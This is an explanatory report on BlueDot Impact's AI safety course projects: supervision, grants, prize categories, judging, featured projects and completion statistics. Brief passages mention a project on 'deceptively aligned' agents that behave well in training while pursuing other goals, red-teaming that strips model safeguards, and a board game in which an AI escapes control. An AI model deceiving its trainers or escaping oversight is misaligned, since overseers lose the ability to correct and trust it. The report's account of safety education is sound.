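# BlueDot Impact's course projects: supervision, prizes and published write-ups

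## How a course project is chosen, supervised and submitted

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses, mostly about the risks of advanced AI. It was founded in Cambridge, England, in August 2022, according to its *Who we are*, and has since moved to London. *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, the web page for its current project course, reports more than 10,000 people trained since 2022 and $71 million raised.

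In its first years, BlueDot was best known for two courses it ran under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. One covered alignment, the technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, and the other covered governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements that might steer AI development.

Both courses had two phases. The learning phase lasted seven to nine weeks. Each week, participants did two or three hours of reading and exercises, then joined a video call of about two hours with their cohort, a small group led by one facilitator. The project phase, which BlueDot also calls the project sprint, took roughly four weeks. Each participant, usually working alone, produced and submitted their own work, such as an experiment, software, a policy paper or an explanatory article. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* gives the workload as around five hours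 a week, which people could fit around a job or a degree.

### How the project phase developed

Course projects began before BlueDot existed, under EA Cambridge, the effective altruism group from which it later grew. In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge ran an early round of the alignment course, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, for 168 participants. After seven weeks of discussion, they could spend about ten hours over four weeks on an optional "capstone" project. The organisers were unsure what the capstone should look like and publicised the details only around week 6. Afterwards, many participants wanted more time, or more support from experts and their cohort. One said a fifteen-minute chat about whether the idea was any good would have helped "immensely".

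The 2022 curriculum, compiled by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, made the project the last part of the course, again allowing four weeks and suggesting at least ten hours of work. Its project ideas included building technical skills (by reimplementing a published paper, for instance), summarising existing work, exploring something new, such as an undocumented property of a language model, and writing a career plan. At least one participant ran experiments. *AI Safety Activities*, a personal web page, links to code and results from a 2022 course project on "deceptively aligned" agents, which behave well in training while pursuing some other goal.

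BlueDot's account of this history is therefore wrong, or at best loosely worded. In *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, a set of instructions for participants, Adam Jones (2024), then BlueDot's technical AI specialist, called the alignment course of early 2023 the first with projects. In a later post, BlueDot Impact added that before 2023 people did the learning phase "and that was it". The claim can be true only of courses run under BlueDot's name, but when BlueDot Impact advertised the 2023 round, it wrote that the same team had run the previous ones.

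The advertisement for the early-2023 projects invited participants to spend the four weeks drawing together their views on the field and starting on the next step in their careers, and many projects leaned towards career planning. In *Who we are*, BlueDot Impact described that sprint as "totally unstructured and not helpful". Jones concluded that participants who wanted to get better at research should do research, because skills transfer poorly from one activity to another.

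The next attempt was the governance course of August 2023, which had project tracks by subject, each with its own readings. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a personal page about the course, lists the readings for a track on building up the governance field, starting in week 9. BlueDot thought the results were much better and published many of them. When the alignment course ran in March 2024, for the first time in a year, BlueDot asked participants for research or some other concrete product in the project phase.

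### The 2024 procedure

The March 2024 alignment course had seven learning sessions, followed by four project sessions numbered 8 to 11. Before session 7, each participant drafted an idea, with help from prompts in the exercises and a list of suggestions. Projects could be about almost anything legal that the participant could connect to AI safety. Participants could continue an existing project, and could work together as long as everyone contributed, though Jones expected most to work alone.

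Participants first had someone else read their project ideas in session 7. According to BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, the script that facilitators followed, participants split into pairs, silently read and annotated each other's plans for seven minutes, and then discussed each plan for another seven.

The timetable then left a spare week. Participants filled in a form with the basic details of their project, which BlueDot used to assign them to a new cohort. They also ran quick tests that might expose a fatal obstacle before the four weeks began. If a test failed, the participant was supposed to consider changing the plan. After session 9, Jones strongly discouraged big changes. He reasoned that an obstacle the early tests hadn't revealed was probably interesting in itself, so an analysis of why the task was harder than it looked would still be a useful result. The rule is sensible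 for such a short project because a participant whose experiment fails still has something to submit.

During the phase participants were to work for at least four hours a week, which makes sixteen hours in all, and to meet their cohort weekly for 30 to 60 minutes. Jones wanted a minimal working version by week 10, followed by requests for specific feedback from the cohort, the course's Slack workspace and people in the intended audience. Earlier participants had spent most of their time planning and reading, and he had seen better projects come from repeated attempts at something narrow. (The BlueDot Impact guidance for the October 2024 round kept "week 10" even though an added learning session had pushed every project session back by one. Read literally, that brought the target forward to the second of the four project meetings. It may just have been an oversight.)

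After session 11, participants submitted their projects to BlueDot for judging. They had to make something public, such as the project itself or a blog post or video about it. Jones recommended that they publish under their own names, but allowed them to use pseudonyms or publish anonymously.

Jones (2024) acknowledged in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants in the first run had wanted guidance and examples before BlueDot had them ready, and that some could not find where to submit. BlueDot had also asked participants to give short presentations to small groups at the closing event, then decided the groups would be too hard to run on Zoom, so some people prepared talks that went unused.

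### A worked example of scoping

Jones asked participants to write down a single primary deliverable and to keep checking whether they could simplify it. His example was a study of how weak-to-strong generalisation works on different types of task.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is what happens when a stronger AI model learns from the answers of a weaker one and ends up better than its teacher. Researchers care about it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model teaching a strong one is a stand-in that they can study now. A basic experiment has three training runs:

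1. Train the weak model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. Call this *W*.
2. Have the weak model label fresh examples, mistakes included, train the strong model on those labels, and measure its accuracy, *T*.
3. Train the strong model on correct answers, to see what it can do with a perfect teacher. Call this *S*.

The usual summary is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers, (*T* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*). If the weak model scores 60% (*W*), the strong model scores 80% with correct answers (*S*), and the strong model scores 72% with the weak model's labels (*T*), it has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

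Such a study can easily grow too large. If a participant wants five tasks and four sizes of model, the four sizes make six weak-and-strong pairs, which means 30 comparisons, or 90 with three training objectives. Jones cut this down to one comparison, in a working, open-source setup with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model and a single task. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The participant should consider more tasks, sizes or models only once that setup works. The same applies to refinements such as bootstrapping, in which labels pass upwards through models of intermediate size, and an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the strong model to favour its own answers where they differ from the weak model's.

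Cutting the project to one task has a drawback that Jones does not mention. One task cannot show how the effect differs between tasks, so the first deliverable no longer answers the participant's original question. After four weeks, the participant may have mostly engineering work, with running code and one number. That is probably the right trade for a beginner with sixteen hours, but readers of the write-up should expect a first step rather than a finding about tasks in general.

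### Supervision by facilitators and peers

Participants got advice on their projects from one another and from their cohort's facilitator, who knew the field but not necessarily the subject of each project. No project had its own research supervisor.

The session plans included little individual supervision. In session 8 each participant had about eight minutes alone with the facilitator to go over the project, the results of the quick tests and the next steps, while the others chatted in pairs. This was the only individual time with the facilitator scheduled in the four project sessions, which added up to just under three hours. Sessions 9 and 10 lasted half an hour. Everyone wrote a short update, pairs spent eight minutes on each person's project, and each participant wrote down what they would finish by the following week. In session 11 the pairs read each other's draft products for fifteen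 minutes before discussing them. Participants could ask for more help on Slack, and Jones urged them to.

Some facilitators also had many projects to follow. BlueDot had begun to hire teaching fellows on short contracts to lead five to ten cohorts each. With five people in a cohort, each fellow could have 25 to 50 projects.

Feedback from the next round, in June 2024, was consistent with this. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that many participants saw accountability as the main benefit of the project sessions, including having to set a weekly goal. They were less happy with the technical help, as people often got stuck on implementation and wanted more support with research engineering. Some also thought 20 hours was too little for a substantive project. A facilitator could collect a weekly goal in a minute, but the format left no time for debugging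 a participant's training code, which can take an evening.

### New cohorts in March, old cohorts in June

In March 2024 BlueDot split up the learning-phase cohorts and formed new ones by subject, so that people with similar projects could help each other using what they knew of the area. It soon judged this a mistake. The change confused participants and facilitators, and BlueDot suspected that people felt less connected to strangers than to the group they had been meeting for weeks. Staff also had to find new meeting times and answer queries about them. From June participants stayed in their original cohorts.

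That brought back the problem the March arrangement was meant to solve. Some June participants found the feedback less useful because their peers worked in different areas and lacked the relevant expertise. BlueDot seems to have accepted this in return for steadier groups. Attendance in the project phase improved, as did the share of participants who submitted something. But in June BlueDot also introduced proposal and write-up templates, firmer weekly check-ins, clearer requirements for peer feedback and examples of good past projects. One round isn't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the cohorts unchanged.

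### Rapid grants

Several participants in March 2024 asked for help with costs. A 70-billion-parameter model, for example, will not run on an ordinary laptop. Jones first advised checking whether cost was really an obstacle, since many models run on free machines and a smaller model or part of a dataset may be enough to test an idea. For those who still needed money, BlueDot started offering rapid grants of £50 to £2,000 for direct costs such as computing, software and travel. Participants spent their own money first and claimed it back with receipts.

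The median application was for £267 and the median grant was £200. BlueDot approved 93% of applications and took 7.2 hours on average to decide. The slowest decision took 31 hours, over a bank holiday weekend. Jones expected the scheme to cost about £2,250 in total, including up to £250 of staff and contractor time.

Two of the round's prize-winners had received grants, and he credited the scheme with several other high-quality projects. Most applicants had told BlueDot that without the money they would drop the project or do a much more limited one, but they said this while asking for the money, which makes it weaker evidence. There were few recipients. An approval rate of 93% requires at least 14 applications, and a payout of about £2,000 at that median suggests there were not many more. Two winners from a group of that size is a good result, though ambitious participants were presumably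 more likely both to apply for grants and to win prizes.

Jones describes a participant who wanted to run some open-source models and feared it would cost thousands. The existence of the scheme prompted them to work out the cost, which came to about £10, and they paid it themselves without ever applying.

The scheme has since grown beyond course projects. In April 2026, Landes (2026) reported 77 grants over the previous few months, totalling more than $50,000, or roughly $650 each. Most still went on computing and access to commercial models. BlueDot Impact raised the ceiling to $10,000 at that point, began funding events and community building, and aimed to make decisions in about five working days. More recently, it has opened its grants to people who have taken none of its courses.

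### The separate Project Sprint

The alignment course that included a project phase no longer runs. Its successor, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, consists of six units of reading and discussion, about 30 hours in all, and has no project phase. Those who want to do a project apply afterwards to the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a separate free course.

The Sprint involves 25 hours of work. Each week participants post updates and join a one-hour check-in with about eight peers and an AI safety expert, who can help with scoping, debugging and ideas for extensions. This partly addresses the 2024 complaint about technical guidance, although one expert still serves a whole group. Graduates of the Technical AI Safety course have priority. Applicants should be comfortable writing code, but those who are not can do a written project instead.

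BlueDot now steers participants towards extending a published paper or improving research software. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and fixed faults in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inner workings of language models. Ngo's curriculum listed similar work in 2022 as technical upskilling. Participants finish by publishing a blog post and a thread on X, and those with the top projects give talks of two or three minutes at BlueDot's online *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*.

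BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers most applicants $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 once they have promising results, paid as reimbursement.

The date of the change in format is only approximate. The built-in phase was still running at the end of 2024, when Jones (2024) announced prizes for the October round's projects on 12 December in *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories*. Early in 2025 BlueDot also offered a five-day version without projects, whose last round began on 24 February (BlueDot Impact, *AI Alignment Fast-Track*). Later that year BlueDot announced a new set of courses, including Technical AI Safety, to start in late 2025. The Sprint was under way by April 2026, when BlueDot named it as a good source of grant projects. It most likely began with the new courses, in late 2025 or the first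 months of 2026.

Governance participants no longer seem to have a project phase. The 2024 governance course had eight weeks of learning and four of project work, with weekly reviews of one to two hours in cohorts grouped by similar projects. BlueDot Impact currently lists its successor, Frontier AI Governance, as 25 hours over five days or five weeks, and the weekly reading and two-hour discussions fill nearly all of that time. The current course list includes no governance counterpart to the Sprint.

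## How projects are judged, rewarded and published

After the last project session, judges marked each submission from 1 to 5 on research quality, communication and relevance. BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful*, an account of a trial in which staff commented on some participants' plans, explains how BlueDot combined the marks. Research quality (*Q*) counted twice, and communication (*C*) and relevance (*R*) once each:

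total = 2*Q* + *C* + *R*

The total could therefore range from 4 to 20. Each project also got an overall rating of low, moderate or high quality. The trial was probably part of the June 2024 alignment course, so other rounds may have used different weights.

Under this formula, a project with 5 for research and 3 for each of the other criteria scores 16, the same as a project with 3 for research and 5 for each of the others. Clear writing on a relevant subject could therefore make up for fairly ordinary research, and BlueDot seems to have wanted this, at least in part. Jones described the criteria as promoting communication, and in June 2024 BlueDot publicised them earlier and more prominently so that participants could write with them in mind.

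BlueDot Impact's *Alignment project guidance*, written for the October 2024 round, said that every project would automatically be considered for a prize, and that BlueDot would choose winners using the scores and "some more subjective judgement at the end". BlueDot also kept the right to change the criteria, and its staff had the final say on every prize.

BlueDot probably needed some discretion in awarding prizes. Half the weight in its formula goes to research quality, which is an awkward measure for a board game or a plan to found an organisation, and BlueDot wanted to reward both. But this discretion means that an outsider cannot work out why one project beat another. A prize shows only that BlueDot's staff thought highly of a project, which is less informative than a published ranking by score.

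### Who did the judging

Until the June 2024 course, BlueDot staff judged projects themselves, with help from some facilitators and from people they knew.

BlueDot advertised for judges for the June round on its website, LinkedIn and the course's Slack workspace. Several newsletters shared the advertisement, including that of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, and this brought in many applications. As a work test, applicants judged a project and wrote feedback on it. Accepted applicants then used an online interface to score projects, flag possible prize-winners and send comments to participants.

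Jones didn't think this had saved BlueDot much time, because staff first had to write the advertisement and adapt their hiring systems to the number of applicants. He expected the benefit to come in later rounds. BlueDot still planned to use contract judges in early 2025. *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, its advertisement for a job running from January to May that year, lists coordinating them among the duties.

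A work test can screen out careless judges, but it doesn't ensure that new judges are as strict as the old ones. This matters when comparing rounds, because the share of submissions rated high-quality rose from 42% to 56% in the same round that the judges changed.

### Deadlines and certificates

In March 2024, BlueDot considered projects for prizes only if participants had submitted them by the deadline. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) expected late projects, which were still arriving, to raise the number of submissions by 1–3%.

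Participants in that round could earn a certificate either by attending almost all of the learning-phase sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of moderate or high quality. An alignment certificate from March 2024 therefore doesn't prove that its holder finished a project.

BlueDot worked out these rules only after participants asked about them. Most questions about certificates were about who qualified, and Jones thought that announcing the criteria earlier might have motivated people. In early July 2024, with the June course under way, BlueDot still hadn't published a clear policy. Several June participants and facilitators then struggled to find the submission deadline, which BlueDot later put on the main course page.

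The governance course had a simpler rule in 2024. According to BlueDot Impact, participants would receive a certificate of completion after submitting a project.

### What the prizes were for

BlueDot offered £1,150 in cash prizes across seven categories for the March 2024 alignment projects, and £800 across four categories for the October 2024 ones. The table combines the two technical categories from March.

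| Category | March 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | £100 for scalable oversight; £100 for interpretability | £200; runner-up £50 |
| AI governance | £200; runner-up £50 | £200; runner-up £50 |
| Interactive deliverable | £200; runner-up £50 | £100; runner-up £50 |
| Education, outreach or community building | £100 | £100; runner-up £50 |
| Organisation building | £200; runner-up £50 | No category |
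| Forecasting, risk analysis or strategy | £100 | No category |
| Total | £1,150 | £800 |

The March list in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment project prize categories* included surprisingly little technical research for a technical course. The prizes for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) totalled £200, less than the £250 available for organisation building. Technical projects in other fields, such as making models harder to attack, had no category of their own.

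To win the organisation-building prize, a participant had to be planning to start an organisation or to significantly influence the strategy of an existing one. BlueDot wanted a clear account of how the organisation would do good, and evidence that the participant had already taken concrete steps towards it. The interactive prize was for a game, simulation, website, visualisation or other tool that let people explore the project's results. The winner of the forecasting and strategy prize had to go beyond summarising existing knowledge and add something new, ideally something that would change how people set priorities in AI safety. BlueDot also promised smaller prizes, such as books on AI safety, to some other projects.

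By October BlueDot had replaced the two technical categories with a single prize for any technical safety research. Technical work could now earn £250 of the £800 in prizes, nearly a third, compared with about a sixth in March. Jones asked for work that improved understanding, introduced a new approach or gave significant insight into a known problem, and he wanted it explained clearly and accessibly. BlueDot had also dropped the organisation-building and forecasting prizes and halved the top interactive prize. The amount and wording of the governance prize stayed the same. It was for progress on a particular intervention, which could be original research, a technical tool or a precise plan for implementing a policy.

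Some of these expectations were high for beginners. In March, BlueDot wanted the winners in scalable oversight and interpretability to make "a significant contribution" to their field, in a project phase that required at least sixteen hours' work. Jones reported that facilitators in that round often felt even the suggested project ideas were too ambitious for newcomers, and that projects overran as a result.

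BlueDot said one purpose of the March prizes was to encourage important work. They can't have had much influence on what people chose to work on, because BlueDot announced them after reading the forms in which participants described their projects. At that stage a participant could still decide to turn some results into an interactive website, for example, but was unlikely to start again in another field. The amounts were also small. Someone who won £200 after working only the minimum sixteen hours earned £12.50 an hour, and most participants won nothing. The prizes probably mattered more as recognition and as a line on a CV than as pay.

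The governance course had its own awards. In the August 2024 round, BlueDot named three projects "Outstanding Governance Project" without ranking them.

### Demo day in place of cash

BlueDot announced the winners of the 2024 alignment prizes at a closing event on Zoom. In March, some participants also presented their projects there at short notice, and Jones reported positive feedback on the event.

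The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint still includes presentations but apparently no longer offers cash prizes. BlueDot mentions no prize money when it advertises the course or the demo day, and rapid grants cover only project costs. BlueDot offers to reward the best work by featuring it on its website and social media and giving the participants behind it a place at the demo day.

That event opens with the lightning talks. According to BlueDot Impact, each person in the audience then picks a project to hear about in more depth, and the presenter leads a smaller group discussion and answers questions. For someone hoping to work in AI safety, half an hour with interested people may well be worth more than £100. The discussion also tests the work better than a prize announcement does, since the audience can ask about weak points.

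BlueDot Impact still does some formal assessment of projects. The outline of its *Technical AI Safety Project*, the material for Sprint participants, ends with a unit that includes evaluation criteria and instructions for submitting a project. The unit before it covers writing up and sharing the work.

### Which projects appear on BlueDot's website

BlueDot's pages for prize-winning projects from 2024 are mostly short. A typical page lists the author, award and course, followed by a summary or excerpt and a link to the full work elsewhere. Some excerpts include the project's question but none of its findings, so readers have to follow the link to judge whether the project deserved its prize.

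Whether BlueDot publishes a project depends on more than its quality. It published none of the alignment projects from early 2023. Jones explained that few had been excellent and that they no longer resembled what the course asked for. But BlueDot had also never asked the authors for permission, and staff would have had to turn each project into a web page.

The published projects can show what a capable participant managed to produce and how much the projects varied in kind. They are poor evidence about the typical project, because BlueDot published only projects that participants had finished and that judges or staff liked. Participants could also continue work they had begun before the course, so a very good write-up may partly reflect that earlier work.

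To judge the typical project, a researcher would need a random sample of everything participants submitted. Much of it should be online, since BlueDot required a public product, though some participants may have used pseudonyms.

### Arguments about policy and biology

In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, one of the three outstanding governance projects of August 2024, Roberts, who had a background in bioethics and global health policy, compared AI red-teaming with gain-of-function research in virology. Both study a danger by provoking it. Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses and any abilities its developers don't know about, while gain-of-function researchers alter a virus or other pathogen so that it can do something new, such as spread more easily.

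Virologists who do this work face heavy regulation and public controversy, but as far as Roberts knew, red-teaming had met with only approval, even from policymakers. Roberts asked whether the similarity was superficial or whether AI regulators could learn something from virology. BlueDot's excerpt ends as Roberts decides to look into the question, so it contains no conclusions.

The analogy is promising but has a weak point. A gain-of-function experiment can create a new pathogen that could infect people if it escaped, whereas red-teamers mostly look for abilities that a model would have whether or not they tested it. The two practices are closer when red-teamers retrain a model to remove its safeguards or publish a working attack, because they have then made something that other people can misuse. An argument for regulating red-teaming like virology would have to separate these cases. The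 claim that red-teaming had met only with approval also needs more support than one newcomer's impression, as Roberts acknowledges by writing "to my knowledge".

The project shows how participants can draw on experience from another profession. Roberts noticed the parallel because of earlier training in bioethics, which an AI researcher on the same course would probably have lacked. That training also makes it hard to say how much of the result came from the course.

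*Enhancing biosecurity with AI agents*, another write-up on BlueDot Impact's blog, instead examines how AI might reduce biological risks. Researchers had already studied whether language models could help terrorists make biological weapons, but testing models for such abilities has limits as a safety measure. The write-up also cites the view that carefully guided technology could make the world more secure, and a 2023 US executive order that called for an assessment of how AI could reduce biological risks. Little research existed on how developers might build AI agents for that purpose, and the project set out to define directions for that research.

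This project surveys the literature and proposes a research agenda, a sensible choice for someone with a few weeks and no laboratory. Its main limitation is that it leaves the hard part, testing the proposals, to others. A proposed use of AI agents may seem promising but fail because the agents are unreliable or help attackers as much as defenders, and a literature survey can't settle either question.

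### A board game about the AI race

*Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) won the interactive prize in the April 2024 governance course. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Abecassis became interested in the race between the leading AI companies during the course and explored how to turn it into a board game.

Each player runs an American AI company and competes for prestige and income, partly by building better tools such as chatbots and coding assistants. Players can fail if foreign rivals overtake the American companies, the US government takes control of them, or an AI system escapes its developers' control.

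A game suits this subject well because, in a race, the best move for one company depends on what the others do. A player who falls behind after a cautious turn will feel a pressure to speed up that a reader of a policy paper may not. But the outcome of a game depends on the rules its designer chose. Too small a penalty for caution makes the race look easy to stop, and too large a penalty makes disaster look inevitable. Players can't tell from the game which version is closer to the truth.

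Foreign developers appear in the game as a danger to the players rather than as roles to play, so everyone at the table sees the race from the American side. Someone playing a Chinese company might come away with a different idea of who is threatening whom. To find out whether the game teaches people anything, Abecassis would also need to test players' understanding before and after a session, which is a separate project from designing the game.

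### An experiment from the Project Sprint

*The Silent Shift*, a 2026 project from the BlueDot Impact Sprint, examines how a company's use of an AI model might change the model's safety behaviour without anyone noticing, particularly when the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on business documents.

The first phase dealt with the simpler case of a model given an identity through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Companies often do this. The author collected 774 responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a freely available Google model with about nine billion parameters, under six identity conditions, or 129 responses per condition if divided evenly.

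The author next looked for the identity inside the model by running probes at all 42 layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Each one used the activity at a single layer to predict which of the six conditions the model was in. The six conditions were equally common, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Accuracy well above that means the layer carries some trace of the identity.

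The trace might be trivial, however. If one system prompt contains the word "bank" and another the word "hospital", a probe can tell them apart by those words alone, even if the model has no broader representation of its assigned identity. The author therefore added a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only word counts, and it did as well as the probes. The author concluded that the probes had picked up surface features and that an identity in the system prompt creates no internal representation.

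The baseline was a good precaution that a beginner could easily have left out. Without it, the author might have reported impressive-looking results from 42 layers that reflected only vocabulary. But the second half of the conclusion is too strong. If the wording reveals the condition, the bag-of-words classifier will score close to 100%, and no probe can beat it, whether or not the model also represents the identity in some deeper way. The result removes the evidence for such a representation but doesn't rule it out.

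A stricter test would be to train the probes on one set of descriptions and evaluate them on new descriptions of the same identities that share none of the words that reveal the identity. The bag-of-words classifier's accuracy should then fall to about 17%. If the probes still did well, the model would have to represent something beyond the vocabulary.

The first phase also does not answer the question in the title. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, whereas a system prompt changes only its instructions, so a negative result for one is weak evidence about the other. The 774 responses all came from one fairly small model, which may not behave like the much larger ones that many companies use.

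Besides a paper, the author produced five blog posts, a set of slides and an audio summary made with NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for working with documents.

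## What BlueDot's course records show about completion and quality

BlueDot's course statistics also cover people who submitted no project or a weaker one than those on its website. Jones published these statistics in retrospectives on the March and June 2024 alignment courses, along with a few figures for the early 2023 course.

| Share of participants (unless stated) | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
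|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 74% (later given as 71%) | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Share of submissions rated high-quality | Not published | 42% | 56% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | Not published | 15% | 28% |

The 2023 figures are the weakest. The 44% is a best estimate because BlueDot Impact wasn't tracking attendance at the start of that year. The 17% covers a different kind of work, since many of those projects were about career planning. The two 2024 courses make a better comparison.

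The share of participants with a top-rated project almost doubled, from about 15% in March to 28% in June. In March, 36% of participants submitted a project, and judges gave 42% of those projects the top rating. In June, 50% submitted, and 56% of the projects got the top rating. Higher submission rates and better ratings contributed about equally to the increase. The share would have risen to 21% if the submission rate alone had changed, and to 20% if the ratings alone had changed.

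### Where participants dropped out

In March 2024 attendance was steady late in the learning phase, at 75% for session 6 and 74% for session 7. It then fell to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last, as Jones reported that July. A fifth of all participants disappeared between two consecutive meetings, just when BlueDot had moved them into new cohorts and they had to start work of their own. (In October, Jones put attendance at the end of the March learning phase at 71%, without explaining the change.)

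Dividing submissions by attendance at the last learning session shows roughly what share of the people who reached the project phase finished it. The figure was 39% in early 2023 (17 out of 44), 49% in March 2024 (36 out of 74) and 75% in June (50 out of 67). Submissions rose from 2023 to March 2024 mainly because far more people stayed through the learning phase. Slightly fewer did in June, perhaps because BlueDot had added a week to the course, so the rise in submissions from March to June came entirely from a higher share of people finishing the project phase.

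Attendance is a weak measure of project work, however. Several March participants met their facilitator one to one instead of joining the project sessions, and others skipped some sessions to work on their projects. Submissions are a better measure, but they also miss some people. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) gives examples including a participant in national security who could not share their project, and people in senior jobs who put other AI safety work first.

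Jones compared the March results with completion rates of 2–15% for other eight-week online courses. That comparison favours BlueDot, because many online courses let anyone enrol, whereas BlueDot selects its participants and puts them in small groups where people notice if someone is missing. BlueDot's own pandemics course of October 2023 is a fairer benchmark. In that course, 62% of participants attended the last learning session, 35% attended the last project session and 25% submitted a project.

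### Why June went better

Besides keeping cohorts together in June, BlueDot had added templates, sample projects, weekly goals and firmer rules for peer feedback. Jones thought these changes might explain the improvement but was "uncertain what exactly did this". BlueDot introduced them all at once and for everyone, so there was no comparison group, and one change may account for nearly all of the improvement.

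Part of the gain may also have come from BlueDot fixing a bug that affected the March course. In that course, BlueDot had started automatically removing people who missed two sessions in a row, and the bug removed some who should have stayed. Jones noticed this only late in the course. Any participants who gave up as a result would have lowered the March figures.

Admissions are a less likely explanation. After March, Jones planned to favour PhD students, who had the highest rate of high-quality projects of any career stage, at 27%. But he published this plan in July, after the June course had begun, so it may not have affected that round. Even a course of only PhD students would have fallen just short of June's 28% if they had done as well as those in March.

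Jones also planned to remove absentees more strictly. If BlueDot excluded the people it removed from the total, the submission rate could rise without any more submissions. For example, 36 submissions from 100 participants is 36%, but from 72 participants it is 50%. Jones doesn't say how he counted the people removed. Excluding them would also have raised learning-phase attendance, but attendance fell, so this is probably not the main explanation.

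The new judges make the rise in quality harder to interpret. Publicizing the judging criteria earlier may also have taught participants to present the same research in a way that scored better. BlueDot could have checked whether standards changed by having the new judges rate some March projects mixed in with the June ones, but Jones doesn't mention such a check.

### A randomised test of staff feedback

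In the June course, BlueDot Impact tested whether comments from its central team helped participants with their projects. It randomly chose 41 project proposals to receive comments and left another 40 without them. Staff suggested ways to narrow each project or make it more novel or useful. Participants in both groups still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator.

The comments did not measurably help. Participants who received them submitted 78% of their projects, compared with 85% in the other group. The shares rated high-quality were 49% and 60%, and the average total scores were 12.5 and 12.7 out of 20. None of these differences was statistically significant.

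BlueDot describes the 49% and 60% as shares of submitted projects, but the group with comments submitted 32 projects, and no whole number out of 32 rounds to 49%. The percentages do match shares of all proposals, 20 out of 41 and 24 out of 40. Among submitted projects, about 63% and 71% were high-quality.

With such small groups, the test rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Within a 95% margin of error, comments could have lowered the share of proposals that became high-quality projects by up to about 33 percentage points or raised it by up to about 10. BlueDot had expected at least a small improvement and concluded that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. It suggested three untested explanations: participants already got enough advice from their cohorts, beginners struggle more with carrying out a project than with the idea, or early criticism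 discouraged them.

The result is a reason to be cautious about the other June changes. Staff comments sounded at least as useful as a template or a sample project, and participants wanted them. In interviews BlueDot Impact held during the course, some participants said they couldn't tell whether their project idea was good because nobody had given them feedback on it.

The two groups in the trial submitted 66 projects between them, so the June round produced at least that many. If March and June had each produced about 70 projects, a gap of 14 points or more in the quality ratings would arise by chance about one time in ten. Jones gives the ratings only as percentages, so the actual margin of error is unknown.

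### What "high-quality" means

Jones called the bar for a high-quality project "genuinely quite high". The work had to be new, well communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. He also said that BlueDot calibrated these ratings less carefully than its decisions on applications.

The marks from the trial suggest a more modest standard. Projects in both groups averaged about 3 out of 5 on each criterion, yet judges put two-thirds of the submissions in the top band. Even if the remaining third averaged only 8 out of 20, the high-quality projects would average about 15 out of 20, or a little under 4 out of 5 on each criterion. That is good work for a short course, but the "high-quality" label doesn't mean that more than half of the projects were outstanding research.

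The rate of high-quality projects in March varied widely between groups. Postdocs and professors had the lowest rate of any career group, at 6%, even though they presumably knew more about research than the PhD students. Jones thought PhD students had more flexible schedules and were doing work close to what they already did. The rate was 30% among people who had heard of the course through LessWrong, an online forum where many members write up small research projects. None of the few participants who came through LinkedIn advertisements produced a high-quality project.

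BlueDot's assessment of applicants hardly predicted whether they would submit a high-quality project. Of those with the strongest applications, 14% did, compared with 12% of the others. Both figures are below the 15% that Jones later gave for the whole course, possibly because of late submissions. Based on interviews, Jones suspected that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier, and some said their jobs already involved similar work. Participants' free time and prior practice at writing up research seem to have mattered a good deal.

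### What participants and facilitators said

March participants, like those in June, valued the project sessions mainly for accountability. BlueDot sent the March survey to everyone it had accepted, including those who dropped out. Of the respondents, 15% named completing an independent project among the most valuable parts of the course, compared with 50% for the group discussions and 63% for the readings and exercises. Only 3% complained that the project sessions were less useful than the learning sessions. One of them said the project sessions had helped with motivation but the open format "wasn't the most helpful".

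Peer feedback was less reliable. Some June participants said it improved their projects, but others complained about the lack of shared expertise and too little time to exchange comments. One suggested pairing people who had made a lot of progress with people who had made little, so that those with more to show would get more time.

The June interviews help explain why some people found it hard to start their projects. Participants were anxious about the project, and one feared it had to involve machine-learning engineering, although an explanatory article or a policy proposal would have been acceptable. Several liked the proposal template and said working through it led them to better ideas. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so the interviews provide little evidence about why people left.

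The June complaints about the 20-hour limit and the lack of engineering help may matter less now that AI tools can write the code. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, a 2026 post for participants in the separate project course, BlueDot Impact recommends using AI for all the coding and spending the roughly 30 hours on choosing experiments, interpreting results and writing.

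That should let a beginner run more experiments in the same time, but it makes the code harder to check. BlueDot advises participants to ask the same model to summarise the code, and to keep questioning it until they are confident that the code runs the experiment they intended. If the model got the experiment wrong, its summary may repeat the mistake. A participant who can't read the code would do better to run it on a case where they already know the right answer.

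### How much research judgement improved

BlueDot wanted the projects to develop what it calls research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Jones thought the June course had done this better than the March one, and gave much of the credit to the proposal template, but he judged that most participants had only gone from "poor" to "okay". He thought written communication had improved since March, "but not by a lot", but that participants had picked up knowledge of the field very well.

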